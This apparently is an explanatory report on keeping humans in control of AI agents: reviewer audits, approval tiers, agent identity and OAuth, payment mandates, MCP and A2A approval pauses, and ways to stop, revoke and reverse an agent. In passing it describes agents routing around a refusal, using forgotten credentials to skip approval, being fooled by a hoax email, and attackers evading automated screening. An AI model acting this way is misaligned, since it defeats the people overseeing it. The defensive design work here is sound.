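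IMDA also advises organisations to audit their reviewers. They can track how often each reviewer rejects or changes an action and how long each takes, and look for reviewers who differ sharply from their colleagues. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that a reviewer is approving actions without reading them. Reviewers also need enough expertise to judge the action. For example, someone who can't write software may be unable to check an agent's code.

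These measures are useful but hard to interpret. If reviewers reject 1% of requests, they may be careless, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. A company can find out by slipping a few deliberately wrong requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. IMDA's list of measures doesn't include this check, and without something like it auditors can suspect careless reviewing but can't confirm it.

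### How companies have sorted actions

Version 1.5 includes case studies from companies that use agents. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. It first scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
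|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos's tiers resemble China's three classes in reverse order, with examples added. A reviewer regularly audits a sample of the Tier 1 work. Dayos considers every Tier 1 action reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. An engineer can revoke access granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have read the files.

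Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, requires approval depending on the type of operation. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run commands on the computer can be permanent for a project or a particular command. It is slightly odd that the more powerful tool gets the longer permission, since commands can also change or delete files. CodeBuddy also checks for suspicious commands and can ask again even if the developer has already approved a similar one. Users and organisations can relax the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

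Two other companies place the human checkpoint at decisions that affect people outside the company. At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, but staff validate them, and the agents make no decisions about credit or accepting customers. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. Its agents also score and rank the candidates, so a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 applications has in effect let the agent reject the other 380. A checkpoint protects outsiders only if the reviewer also sees some of the cases the agent ranked low.

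Terminal 3, a data privacy company, asks for one approval to cover many payments. Before each monthly payroll, its human resources director issues an authorisation that sets limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. The system then blocks anything outside those limits. This takes much less work than approving every salary, though a wrong salary within the limits would still go through.

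The companies supplied these accounts after IMDA asked for examples of how to apply its framework. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but none of the five companies reports how many mistakes its reviewers caught or missed. Although the cases are good evidence that businesses can sort actions in practice, they provide almost no evidence that this sorting prevents harm.

### When a review is worth its cost

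Whether a review is worthwhile is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a company's purchasing agent is about to place an order, and let:

- p be the chance that the order is wrong,
- d be the share of wrong orders that a reviewer catches,
- L be the loss if a wrong order goes through,
- c be the cost of one review, including the delay.

A review prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so requiring approval is worthwhile when this loss is greater than c.

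Suppose, using invented figures, that p = 0.01, d = 0.5 and c = $5. One order in 100 is wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $5. If a mistake would cost $20,000, a review saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100 on average, well above its cost. For a $200 mistake, the average saving is only $1, so the review isn't worth paying for. The break-even point is a loss of $5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $1,000.

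It would be a mistake to turn this into a rule that a person approves every order above $1,000, because the loss can be very different from the price:

| Order | Loss if wrong | Average saving from a review | Does a $5 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 of custom-made parts, no returns | $20,000 | $100 | Yes |
| $20,000 of laptops, free returns | $300 in staff time and delay | $1.50 | No |
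| $200 of printed leaflets, no returns | $200 | $1 | No |
| $200 software subscription that renews into a $9,000 contract | $9,000 | $45 | Yes |

Reversibility and legal effect therefore enter the formula through L. L should also include harm to outsiders and leaks of their data, but a company that counts only its own losses will leave these out and review too little. This is a good reason for the law to require some approvals that a business would not choose. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10,000. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million should review more than the formula suggests.

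The result depends heavily on d. If a tired reviewer catches only 10% of wrong orders, the break-even loss rises from $1,000 to $5,000. Lowering the approval threshold can therefore add reviews that cost more than they save, and the extra workload may make reviewers worse at catching the expensive mistakes.

The company must also estimate p, which takes a lot of data. If the agent has placed 300 similar orders without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. And p can change suddenly if a supplier redesigns its website or the provider updates the model.

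### Where sorting fails

Deciding whether each action needs approval on its own can miss harm that builds up over several actions. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little. Reading or recording an inventory figure would normally count as harmless, so the error would pass the first check, and the later orders would look reasonable given that figure.

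A threshold for each order can also miss a large total. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a part number and buys $20,000 of the wrong part in 100 orders of $200. No single order is large enough to need approval. If the mistakes were unrelated, skipping review would make sense, because reviewing all 100 orders would cost $500 and save only about $100. But because a single misreading caused all of them, one $5 review of the whole purchase plan would have had an even chance of preventing the entire loss. Companies should set limits on totals over a day or week as well as on single orders.

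Steps that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to open web pages. If it opens a page whose address contains a customer's details, it sends those details to whoever runs the site, although each step looked like reading. IMDA recommends taint tracing, or mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, takes a blunter approach. By default, it restricts agents that come with outside software to that software, because vendors may not have fully tested how the agents behave across several systems.

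A different failure occurs when an agent classifies its own actions. If the instructions are "ask before anything high-stakes", the agent decides what is high-stakes. An agent that mistakes the live customer database for a test copy will not ask before deleting it, so the same error causes the harm and removes the check. IMDA, like Reavis, prefers fixed rules that software enforces.

Even fixed rules can depend on the agent's judgment. People at Dayos scored the types of request in advance, but the agent reads each request and works out how to handle it. Dayos puts an "access request" in Tier 1 and a "permission modification" in Tier 3, but an employee could describe the same change either way. If the agent relies on the employee's wording, it may make a change that it should not make. It would be safer to check what the action does and send any command that alters permissions to an engineer,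 however the employee describes it.

Deciding which actions need a person's approval is difficult when an agent operates a computer through its screen. The scaffolding may register a click on "Save draft" and a click on "Send" as the same action at slightly different positions. A rule that allows or blocks clicks can't distinguish them, and a second model that interprets the screen can make mistakes. A company can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent separate tools for saving and sending, though this makes the agent less flexible.

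No list will cover every action an agent might take. IMDA suggests denying an action by default if no approval policy exists for it or if the person who should approve it is unreachable. This will delay some harmless actions, and somebody has to keep adding them to the list or users will be tempted to switch the default off.

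## How an agent is identified and given limited authority

Suppose the dental practice runs three agents, for purchasing, appointments and invoices, and all three log in to suppliers' websites with the manager's password. One of them starts placing strange orders. The suppliers' records show only that "the manager" placed them, so nobody can tell which agent to stop. Changing the password would lock out all three agents and any staff who use the same login.

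A veto also depends on knowing whom the agent is working for, because that determines whose approval counts. For example, a receptionist's approval shouldn't be enough for their agent to spend €2,000. The limited power to act that a person or organisation gives an agent is called delegated authority. Unless its limits are recorded, software can't tell when an action exceeds them and needs a person's approval.

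### Granting access step by step

Many online services already use a standard called OAuth to give other programs limited access, for example when a user says yes to "Allow this app to see your calendar?" Suppose the practice keeps its stock spreadsheet online and the manager wants the purchasing agent to read it.

1. The scaffolding sends the manager to the spreadsheet service's own sign-in page. The manager types the password there, so the agent never sees it.
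2. The service shows what the agent is requesting, and the manager agrees. OAuth calls such a permission a scope. Here the scope is to read this spreadsheet, but not to change it or open others.
3. The service issues an access token, a string of characters that represents the permission. It might expire after an hour.
4. The scaffolding attaches the token to every request. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. If the model tries to edit the spreadsheet, the service refuses.
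5. The service logs each request under both the agent's identity and the manager's. The manager can revoke the permission at any time.

A revoked token can keep working until it expires, because many services check its signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer. This is a good reason to issue tokens that expire within minutes.

An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces this risk. The agent must prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

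Like a spending ceiling, OAuth limits what an agent can do but doesn't check whether it acts sensibly within those limits.

### What NIST proposes

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercially available products. The concept paper identifies five areas of work: distinguishing agents from people, managing agents' permissions, linking each agent to its user, logging what agents do, and tracking where their instructions and data came from. This tracking could help a company defend against hostile web pages, for example by blocking any payment that an agent proposes after reading an untrusted page.

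Booth and colleagues mostly want to apply standards that already exist:

| Standard | What it could do for agents |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Grant limited access through tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Confirm who has signed in |
| SPIFFE | Give a running program an identity that it can prove |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove an agent's accounts across many systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Apply detailed access rules and update them when circumstances change |
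| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect agents to tools, with OAuth handling permissions |

These standards leave some hard problems open, and the concept paper lists many of them as questions. One is how to give an agent the minimum access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. Access is easy to limit for an agent that orders gloves, but an agent asked to find out why sales fell may need databases that nobody thought of beforehand. Another question is what to do when an agent combines several sources, since the result can be more sensitive than any one of them. Booth and colleagues also ask how to bind an agent's identity to a person's so that human approvals work properly. This gap is significant because a veto needs that link.

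The project would initially cover only agents inside organisations, where the organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. It would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would be little help to a glove supplier that receives an order from a customer's agent.

NIST takes a firmer position in the August post, which draws on public comments on the concept paper. NIST says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It acknowledges that this is harder for consumers' agents, because a business has little control over them and may mistake an agent for its user if the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, is in the early stages of work on credentials that tie an agent to a user.

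NIST promised a further post on the principles of durable agent design. In October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second blog post in the series. Neither post is a standard that a product can be certified against. The project is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

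### Mandates for agent payments

Card payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy" on a website. If an outside agent does it instead, the shop needs other evidence that the customer agreed.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide such evidence, and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, two FIDO working groups are continuing to standardise the protocol, and a public GitHub repository hosts the latest version. That version was 0.2 in late August 2026. The roadmap for version 0.1 focused on purchases with the buyer present. Version 0.2 also covers purchases an agent makes while the buyer is away.

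The protocol's main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the buyer has authorised. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, but others can check it, and any change to the record makes it invalid. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a payment mandate, which covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related commerce protocol, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

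**With the buyer present**, the dental practice's order for 34 boxes of gloves would work like this:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout for €238.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", which is a screen that displays the purchase to the manager. Ordinary code must run this screen, not a language model.
3. The manager approves the purchase, and the mandates are now signed.
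4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the card details. The provider checks it and releases a payment credential limited to this purchase.
5. The agent gives the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop. The mandate contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the checkout that the manager saw. The shop checks that it matches, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers this purchase.
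6. The agent receives signed receipts for the goods and the payment.

If the agent switched the gloves for aprons after the manager approved, the fingerprints would no longer match and the shop would have to reject the order.

**With the buyer absent**, the agent needs authority before the basket exists. One of the examples in AP2 is a buyer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The process is:

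1. The agent repeats the request back to the buyer, who confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint.
2. The buyer authorises "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a particular basket. They also name the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The buyer leaves. When tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs the checkout.
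4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key and sends them with the open ones.
5. The shop and the credential provider check the purchase against the buyer's conditions. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can make the buyer come back and confirm.

Only the first case has a human in the loop. In the second, the buyer normally has no chance to refuse the particular tickets.

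### What a mandate can't prove

A mandate shows what the buyer signed, which may not be what the buyer wanted. Software can easily check that tickets cost less than $1,000, but "close to the main stage" is much harder to check. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition only if they specify exactly how to evaluate them, so someone would have to translate "close" into, say, a list of seating blocks. If the agent chose the wrong blocks and the buyer signed without looking at a seating plan, every later check would still succeed. AP2 doesn't protect against this kind of mistake because the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants.

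The evidence is also weaker if one company plays several roles, which the specification allows. The company that provides the agent can also provide the trusted surface. A shop may accept a signature because it trusts the agent's provider, without a separate credential from the buyer. In a dispute, the proof of consent could then come from the company whose agent made the mistake.

The rule against using the same authority twice is also weak. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless the first attempt has been rejected, but it is the shopping agent that must follow this rule, and the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. A careful credential provider would keep its own record of used mandates.

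The mandates and receipts together can help settle disputes, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve them. If the agent buys tickets in the wrong block, a signed record helps establish what happened but doesn't determine who should bear the loss.

EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV specifications for payment cards, is working on the same problem as AP2 and has requested feedback on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today. If the two efforts diverge, a shop may have to support both or turn some agents away.

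### Permissions broader than the task

A manager can grant only the permissions that a service offers. An email service might let an agent send messages from the practice's account, but have no option to restrict the agent to emailing two suppliers. If the service supports Rich Authorization Requests, another extension to OAuth, the manager can grant much more specific permissions, such as one payment of a stated amount to a named recipient.

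Limiting an agent's access is harder when it runs on someone's own computer. A coding agent often uses the developer's account, so it can do nearly everything the developer can, including opening files that contain passwords. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. For example, an agent that finds card details in a file could pay without going through the approval step. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach.

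### Shared credentials

Users often share their passwords with agents because that is the quickest way to get the agents working. The service then can't distinguish the agent from its user, so a log entry no longer proves that a person took the recorded action. Large organisations also have trouble identifying agents. In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

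Separate identities take work to set up and maintain. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, so a dental practice is more likely than a bank to keep sharing one login. NIST recognises that secure methods for consumers will also have to be easy to use.

An agent can also serve several people and have more authority than some of them. Suppose the whole practice uses one agent that has the manager's permissions. The receptionist could ask it for everyone's salaries, and the payroll system would accept the request because the agent is authorised. To prevent this, the system must check the permissions of the person making the request as well as the agent's own.

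### Authority passed between agents

The purchasing agent may use a second agent to compare prices. This sub-agent needs to read web pages but doesn't need to spend money. If the first agent passes on its own token, however, the sub-agent can also spend up to €300, and the shop's log will show only the first agent.

The usual remedy is to narrow the authority each time an agent passes it on. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents. A service at the end of the chain could then check where a request started and refuse anything outside the original limits.

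Giving each sub-agent less authority than its parent does not always keep their combined authority within the parent's limit. If the purchasing agent has €300 and allows each of three sub-agents to spend up to €200, together they can spend €600. Somebody has to keep a running total of what all three spend and count it against the €300. The same applies to limits on emails sent or records opened.

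Standards for delegation chains are unfinished. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists repeated delegation between agents among the use cases that need robust authorisation. The current AP2 specification notes that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but leaves this out of scope. Until services can check a whole chain, it is safer to let sub-agents gather information and reserve the power to pay, send or delete for one identified agent.

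## How an agent pauses for approval

Suppose the dental practice requires approval for any action that affects more than five patients. Its appointments agent reads an email with the news that Dr Brandt is ill and a request to cancel all of Thursday's appointments. The agent finds 14 and prepares to cancel them and text the patients.

### One approval, step by step

1. The model outputs a call to the booking tool, with the 14 appointments and the text of the message. No patient has received anything yet.
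2. The scaffolding compares the call with the practice's rules and holds it, because it affects more than five patients. The rule is ordinary code outside the model, so an email that fools the model can't switch it off.
3. The scaffolding saves the exact call, the progress of the task and a time limit. The manager can then answer an hour later, even if the computer has restarted in the meantime.
4. The manager's phone shows a description of the action.
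5. The manager approves the call, refuses it or edits it. The scaffolding records the answer, who gave it and when.
6. After a yes, the scaffolding runs the saved call and returns the result to the model. After a no, it drops the call and reports the refusal to the model.

The scaffolding must run the call it saved. If the model wrote the call again, the new version might include a fifteenth patient or different wording that the manager never approved.

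A good approval record includes the agent's proposal, the person's decision with any edits, and the result of the action. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, keeps all three. If a patient receives a wrong message, the practice can see whether the mistake was in the agent's draft or the manager's edits.

The model receives a refusal as more text and continues the task. It may try to reach the same goal another way, for instance by emailing the 14 patients. The approval rule therefore has to cover every tool that could contact patients or change their bookings.

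### When nobody answers

If the manager is on a plane, the system can refuse the action, keep waiting, or go ahead once a veto window has closed.

Refusing suits actions that would do serious or permanent harm if wrong, such as deleting records or paying a new supplier. It also suits proposals that go out of date quickly, like a flight at this morning's price. The drawback is that useful work doesn't get done, and the task may stop halfway.

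Waiting for approval works well when delay does little harm, such as when an agent is publishing a new page on the practice's website. But a forgotten request can block a task for weeks. Glukhov's *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* calls an approval that waits three days without escalation "a stuck workflow" and recommends timeouts. After a long wait, the system should also check that the action still makes sense, since a text meant for Thursday's patients is useless on Friday.

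Going ahead when nobody objects in time suits routine, reversible actions for which delay does more harm than an occasional mistake, such as reordering the usual gloves from a shop with free returns. The person can veto an action only if they receive the notice and have time to read it. A two-hour window that opens at 11 pm can close while the person is asleep, and an attacker who can trigger the request can choose that hour. Counting only working hours towards the window is safer.

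The choice between refusing and going ahead can be put as a rough calculation. As in the formula for reviews, p is the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let D be the loss if a right one doesn't. Going ahead on silence costs p × L on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × D. With invented figures:

| Action | p | L | D | Average cost of going ahead | Average cost of refusing |
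|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual gloves | 0.01 | €240 | €500 in cancelled treatments | €2.40 | €495 |
| Pay a deposit to a new supplier | 0.05 | €6,000 | €20 for a day's delay | €300 | €19 |

None of the defaults suits Thursday's cancellations well. If the system refuses or waits and Dr Brandt really is ill, 14 people travel for nothing, but if it goes ahead and the email is a hoax, they lose their appointments. The practice would do better to send the request to a second person, such as the receptionist, before any default applies.

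### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's application, through a part called the client, to servers that provide tools. In its specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that allows exceptions for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The standard is voluntary, so even a MUST binds only products that claim to follow it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, recommends ("SHOULD"), but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, and log the tool's use. The application decides which operations are sensitive and what the confirmation prompt looks like.

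A draft overview from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses stricter wording but doesn't make consent a formal requirement. It says hosts (the applications that run the agents) "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it gives "must" its formal meaning only in capitals. It also says the protocol can't enforce such principles. Many products don't ask before every call, and a post by MCP's maintainers treats automatic approval of read-only tools as normal.

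MCP has firmer rules for elicitation, which is when a server asks the user a question during a call. For example, a booking server could ask whether to cancel all 14 appointments. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the client MUST make clear which server is asking and offer clear ways to decline and cancel. Servers MUST NOT request passwords or payment credentials through a form. They have to send the user to a web page instead, and the client MUST show the full address and get consent before opening it.

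The user's answer can be accept, decline or cancel. Cancel means the user made no explicit choice, perhaps because they closed the window or it failed to load. This prevents a server from treating a closed window as acceptance, though the server may ask again later.

Elicitation has two weaknesses as an approval step. A form can contain default answers, which clients that support defaults SHOULD fill in, so a server could send a yes/no question with "yes" already selected. The server also receives only the client's reply, which doesn't show whether a person clicked "accept" or the client answered by itself.

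The July version also changed how a call pauses. The server now ends the call with a result marked "input required", and the client gets the answer and sends the whole call again. The server can hand its saved state to the client, which returns it with the second call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat this state as something an attacker may control, and to protect it against tampering if it affects authorisation. It also recommends that the state expire soon and be tied to the user and the original request, which would prevent a yes to 14 cancellations from authorising a different call.

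The same approval could still be used twice unless the server prevents it. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter article, warns that resuming a paused call is technically a retry, so an action such as paying for a glove order could run a second time. According to NSA guidance from May 2026, which the article cites, MCP does not directly enforce protection against such repeats.

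The Model Context Protocol (MCP) says that servers MUST NOT assume a request for approval will be answered, but it doesn't specify what they should do if no answer comes. An optional extension for long jobs, *Tasks*, lets a server mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed, which has the same effect as a refusal. The server can also set no limit and wait forever.

### What A2A requires

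The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, lets one agent give work to another. The receiving agent can pause a task when it needs more information or authorisation. Unless the caller has asked for an immediate reply, A2A requires the call to return when the task pauses, so the caller learns that the task is waiting.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds open infrastructure for agents, gives an example in which an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow, and to fix it if that is safe. The agent passes the job to a specialist agent, which can read the logs freely but needs approval to restart the payments service. The specialist pauses its task, the first agent pauses its own, and the request goes to the engineer. The engineer sees the proposed restart alongside the original goal,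 and AGNTCY argues that the engineer needs both to judge the request.

Nobody has yet built the link between AGNTCY's approval rules and A2A's pause, and the authorisation that comes back has no standard format. An A2A request also describes the work in free text, so a rule about restarts has no exact name to match. For now, the check happens only when the specialist calls a tool.

Under A2A, the chain of requests doesn't have to end with a person. Each recipient may reject the request, negotiate, fulfil it directly, or contact "another human, agent, or service". A business that wants a human veto must therefore add that requirement itself.

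A2A also leaves open what an approval covers. According to AGNTCY, the current draft forbids agents from treating the pause itself as authorisation. It also forbids them from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the application, the credential issuer or a protocol extension provides for it.

The main provisions compare as follows:

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
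| Mandatory | Show which server is asking; let the user decline or cancel; keep passwords and payment credentials out of forms | Check authorisation on every operation; don't treat a pause as authorisation (draft) |
| Recommended | Let a person deny any tool call; confirm sensitive operations; show the inputs; keep a log | Send credentials directly to the agent that needs them, over a secure channel |
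| Left to the application | Which operations are sensitive; the design of the prompt; what happens on silence | Whether a person decides; what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |

A supplier can truthfully advertise support for either protocol without offering a useful veto. Buyers should ask to see the approval prompt and find out what happens if they ignore it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

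To decide well, the manager needs to know exactly what the agent will do, whom it affects, whether anyone can undo it and where the instruction came from. Here are two ways to ask about Thursday's appointments:

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Allow the agent to use the booking tool?" | "Cancel 14 appointments on Thursday and send this text: 'Dr Brandt is ill. Please call us to rebook.'" |
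| People affected | Not shown | "14 patients (see list), including 2 with urgent treatment" |
| Can it be undone? | Not shown | "You can restore an appointment until someone else books the slot. You can't recall the texts." |
| Source | Not shown | "Email received at 07:42 from an address that is not on the staff list" |

The last line would probably change the decision, because a manager who sees it will phone Dr Brandt. Given only the poor request, the manager may well assume that the agent is sending reminders.

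Ordinary code should fill in these details from the saved call, the booking system and the email's data. If the model writes the description, it may repeat its mistake and report that the message came from Dr Brandt. A summary by the model can help with a long action, but it should appear next to the exact details.

Existing systems supply only some of this information. AGNTCY's approval notifications show which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it wants to use. MCP lets servers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a post by the maintainers, reported in March that no client showed these labels in approval prompts. The labels also don't show whether an action can be undone. A proposal described the same month (Model Context Protocol, 2026) would add a label for this, to distinguish moving a file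 to the trash from deleting it permanently.

### Asking less often

**Batching** combines several actions in one request. The manager could approve tomorrow's 40 appointment reminders in one list, and MCP similarly lets a server send the user several questions in one round. However, each item gets less attention, and the first reminder has to wait until the list is complete. The manager should be able to remove one wrong reminder without rejecting the other 39.

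**Standing permissions** let the agent repeat a kind of action without asking again. The manager grants them before knowing the details of each case, so can't check whether each action fits the circumstances. "Always allow texts to patients" would have allowed the hoax cancellations. A permission to send the standard reminder, once per appointment, until the end of the month would avoid nearly as many requests with much less risk.

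**Spending limits** let an agent make small purchases without asking for approval, but they restrict only the amount, so nobody confirms that each purchase is needed. Similar limits can apply to the number of texts the agent sends or cancellations it makes.

**Automated screening** approves the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. The screen can be a set of rules or a second model. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses MCP's tool labels to decide which tool calls need approval. Whoever runs the server writes the labels, and a dishonest operator can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. MCP therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive by default, although the maintainers note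 that not all clients follow this default strictly.

Labels on single tools also miss dangerous combinations of tools. A screen may therefore need to become stricter during a task, for instance after the agent has read an email from outside the practice.

Screening can save the reviewer a lot of work. In an invented example, if an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the screen flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest, the reviewer gets 18 + 49 = 67 requests instead of 1,000. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions they see will stop nine, compared with ten if they had read everything. This assumes that the screen's mistakes are random, but an attacker will look for the kind of action that the screen always passes.

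No person sees the actions that screening approves. In the example, two harmful actions go ahead this way, and no one could discover them from the reviewer's own records. The practice can estimate how often harmful actions are approved by having a person check a random sample of the approved actions, including those that looked entirely safe.

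## Stopping, overriding and reversing an agent at work

Approval steps don't catch every mistake, so the dental practice also needs ways to intervene while an agent is working and after it has finished. It can interrupt the agent, revoke its access, override its output or reverse what it has done. A single "off switch" can't do all of this, because an agent that has stopped may still hold a valid token, and revoking its access won't bring back money it has already spent.

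### Four ways to intervene

**Interrupting** an agent prevents its next step. The scaffolding checks for a stop signal before every tool call and runs no more calls once it finds one. It helps to build both a pause, which lets the current step finish and saves the agent's progress, and a kill, which ends the program at once. Both must work without the agent's cooperation, so the control has to be outside the model. The EU AI Act's duty to provide a stop function concerns this kind of intervention. The practice must also decide who may press stop, and who does it when the manager is away.

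**Revoking access** cancels the agent's passwords, keys and tokens. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (Synergetic Solutions, 2026), a consultancy's fictional training exercise, describes a support agent at a 35-person software company that starts editing the records of customers not mentioned in its task. Its credential covers every customer's data and should have expired after 90 days, but nobody had put it on the list for replacement. The team doesn't know whether the agent is faulty, an outsider has the credential, or a customer has tricked the agent through a support ticket. Revoking the credential would help in all three cases, while stopping the agent would not stop an outsider who has the credential.

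To cut off an agent quickly, a company needs separate credentials for its agents and a list of everything that relies on each credential. Without the list, staff hesitate because they don't know what else will stop working. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets (such as passwords and keys) that the security company GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian is a vendor in this field and the figure isn't specific to agents, but it suggests that many companies would struggle to cut off an agent in minutes.

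**Overriding** replaces the agent's output with a person's decision. For example, the appointments agent marks a patient's toothache as routine and the dentist changes it to urgent. The software needs a field that the dentist can edit, a record of both values, and a lock on the dentist's answer. Without the lock, an agent that sorts the list again every hour may change the patient back to routine. Any program that has already used the old value, such as the one that sends appointment times, also needs the correction.

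**Reversing** an action restores things to how they were, or as near as possible. The simplest preparation is a backup, but restoring the noon backup at 3 pm also erases everything the staff entered in between. A log that stores the old value with each of the agent's changes lets the practice undo only those changes. An action outside the practice's own systems needs a second action to compensate for it, such as a refund or a correction by email, often before a deadline.

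The practice should normally interrupt the agent before reversing anything, because an agent that is still running may detect that its work is missing and redo it.

### When stopping does harm

A program that moves €4,800 from one bank account to another must subtract the sum from the first and add it to the second. If it stopped between the two steps, the money would be missing from both accounts. Database engineers prevent this by combining the steps into a transaction, which either happens completely or doesn't happen at all.

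An agent's task often lacks this protection because it involves several companies' systems. Suppose the invoices agent has to pay a dental laboratory €4,800 through the bank and then mark the invoice as paid in the accounting software. If the manager presses stop between these steps, the laboratory has its money but the invoice still looks unpaid, and somebody may well pay it again.

Database changes can fail in the same way. An agent might be stopped after moving 1,200 of 2,000 patient records to a new booking system. If the reminder program reads only the new system, the other 800 patients won't get reminders.

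Stopping too many systems is also harmful. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns in its incident-response framework that a company may suspend more systems than it needs to if it can't establish how far an AI incident has spread. The dental practice could make this mistake by shutting down all online booking because it didn't know which of its three agents had gone wrong.

The aim is therefore to bring the system to a safe state, not just to stop it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually known by its number, TS 8200, defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It counts uncertain states as unsafe. For the invoices agent, a safe state could mean that:

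- no new payment can leave the account through the agent,
- the bank has confirmed or rejected every payment the agent ordered,
- the accounting software matches the bank's records.

By this definition, an agent that has stopped while the outcome of a payment is unknown is not yet in a safe state.

### From stop to restart

On Friday afternoon the invoices agent is working through 12 invoices. The manager sees that the agent misread the account number on the fifth and paid a stranger. By then it has also sent the sixth payment, but the bank has not confirmed it.

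1. **Stop.** The manager presses pause, and the scaffolding starts no more payments. It can't recall the sixth, so it records the outcome as unknown.
2. **Contain.** The manager revokes the agent's access to the bank, cancels any jobs it has scheduled and saves a copy of the log. Staff keep their own access to the account, but the manager tells them not to pay any of the 12 invoices by hand yet.
3. **Restore.** The bank confirms that the sixth payment went through, so the manager marks that invoice as paid. The manager also asks the bank to recall the fifth payment and corrects the account number. The bank may not recover the money, but the records are now right and the system is in a safe state.
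4. **Restart.** The practice adds a check that compares each account number with the supplier's file. It gives the agent a new token and requires approval for every payment for the first week. The agent starts from the bank's records, because its own notes may still contain the wrong number.

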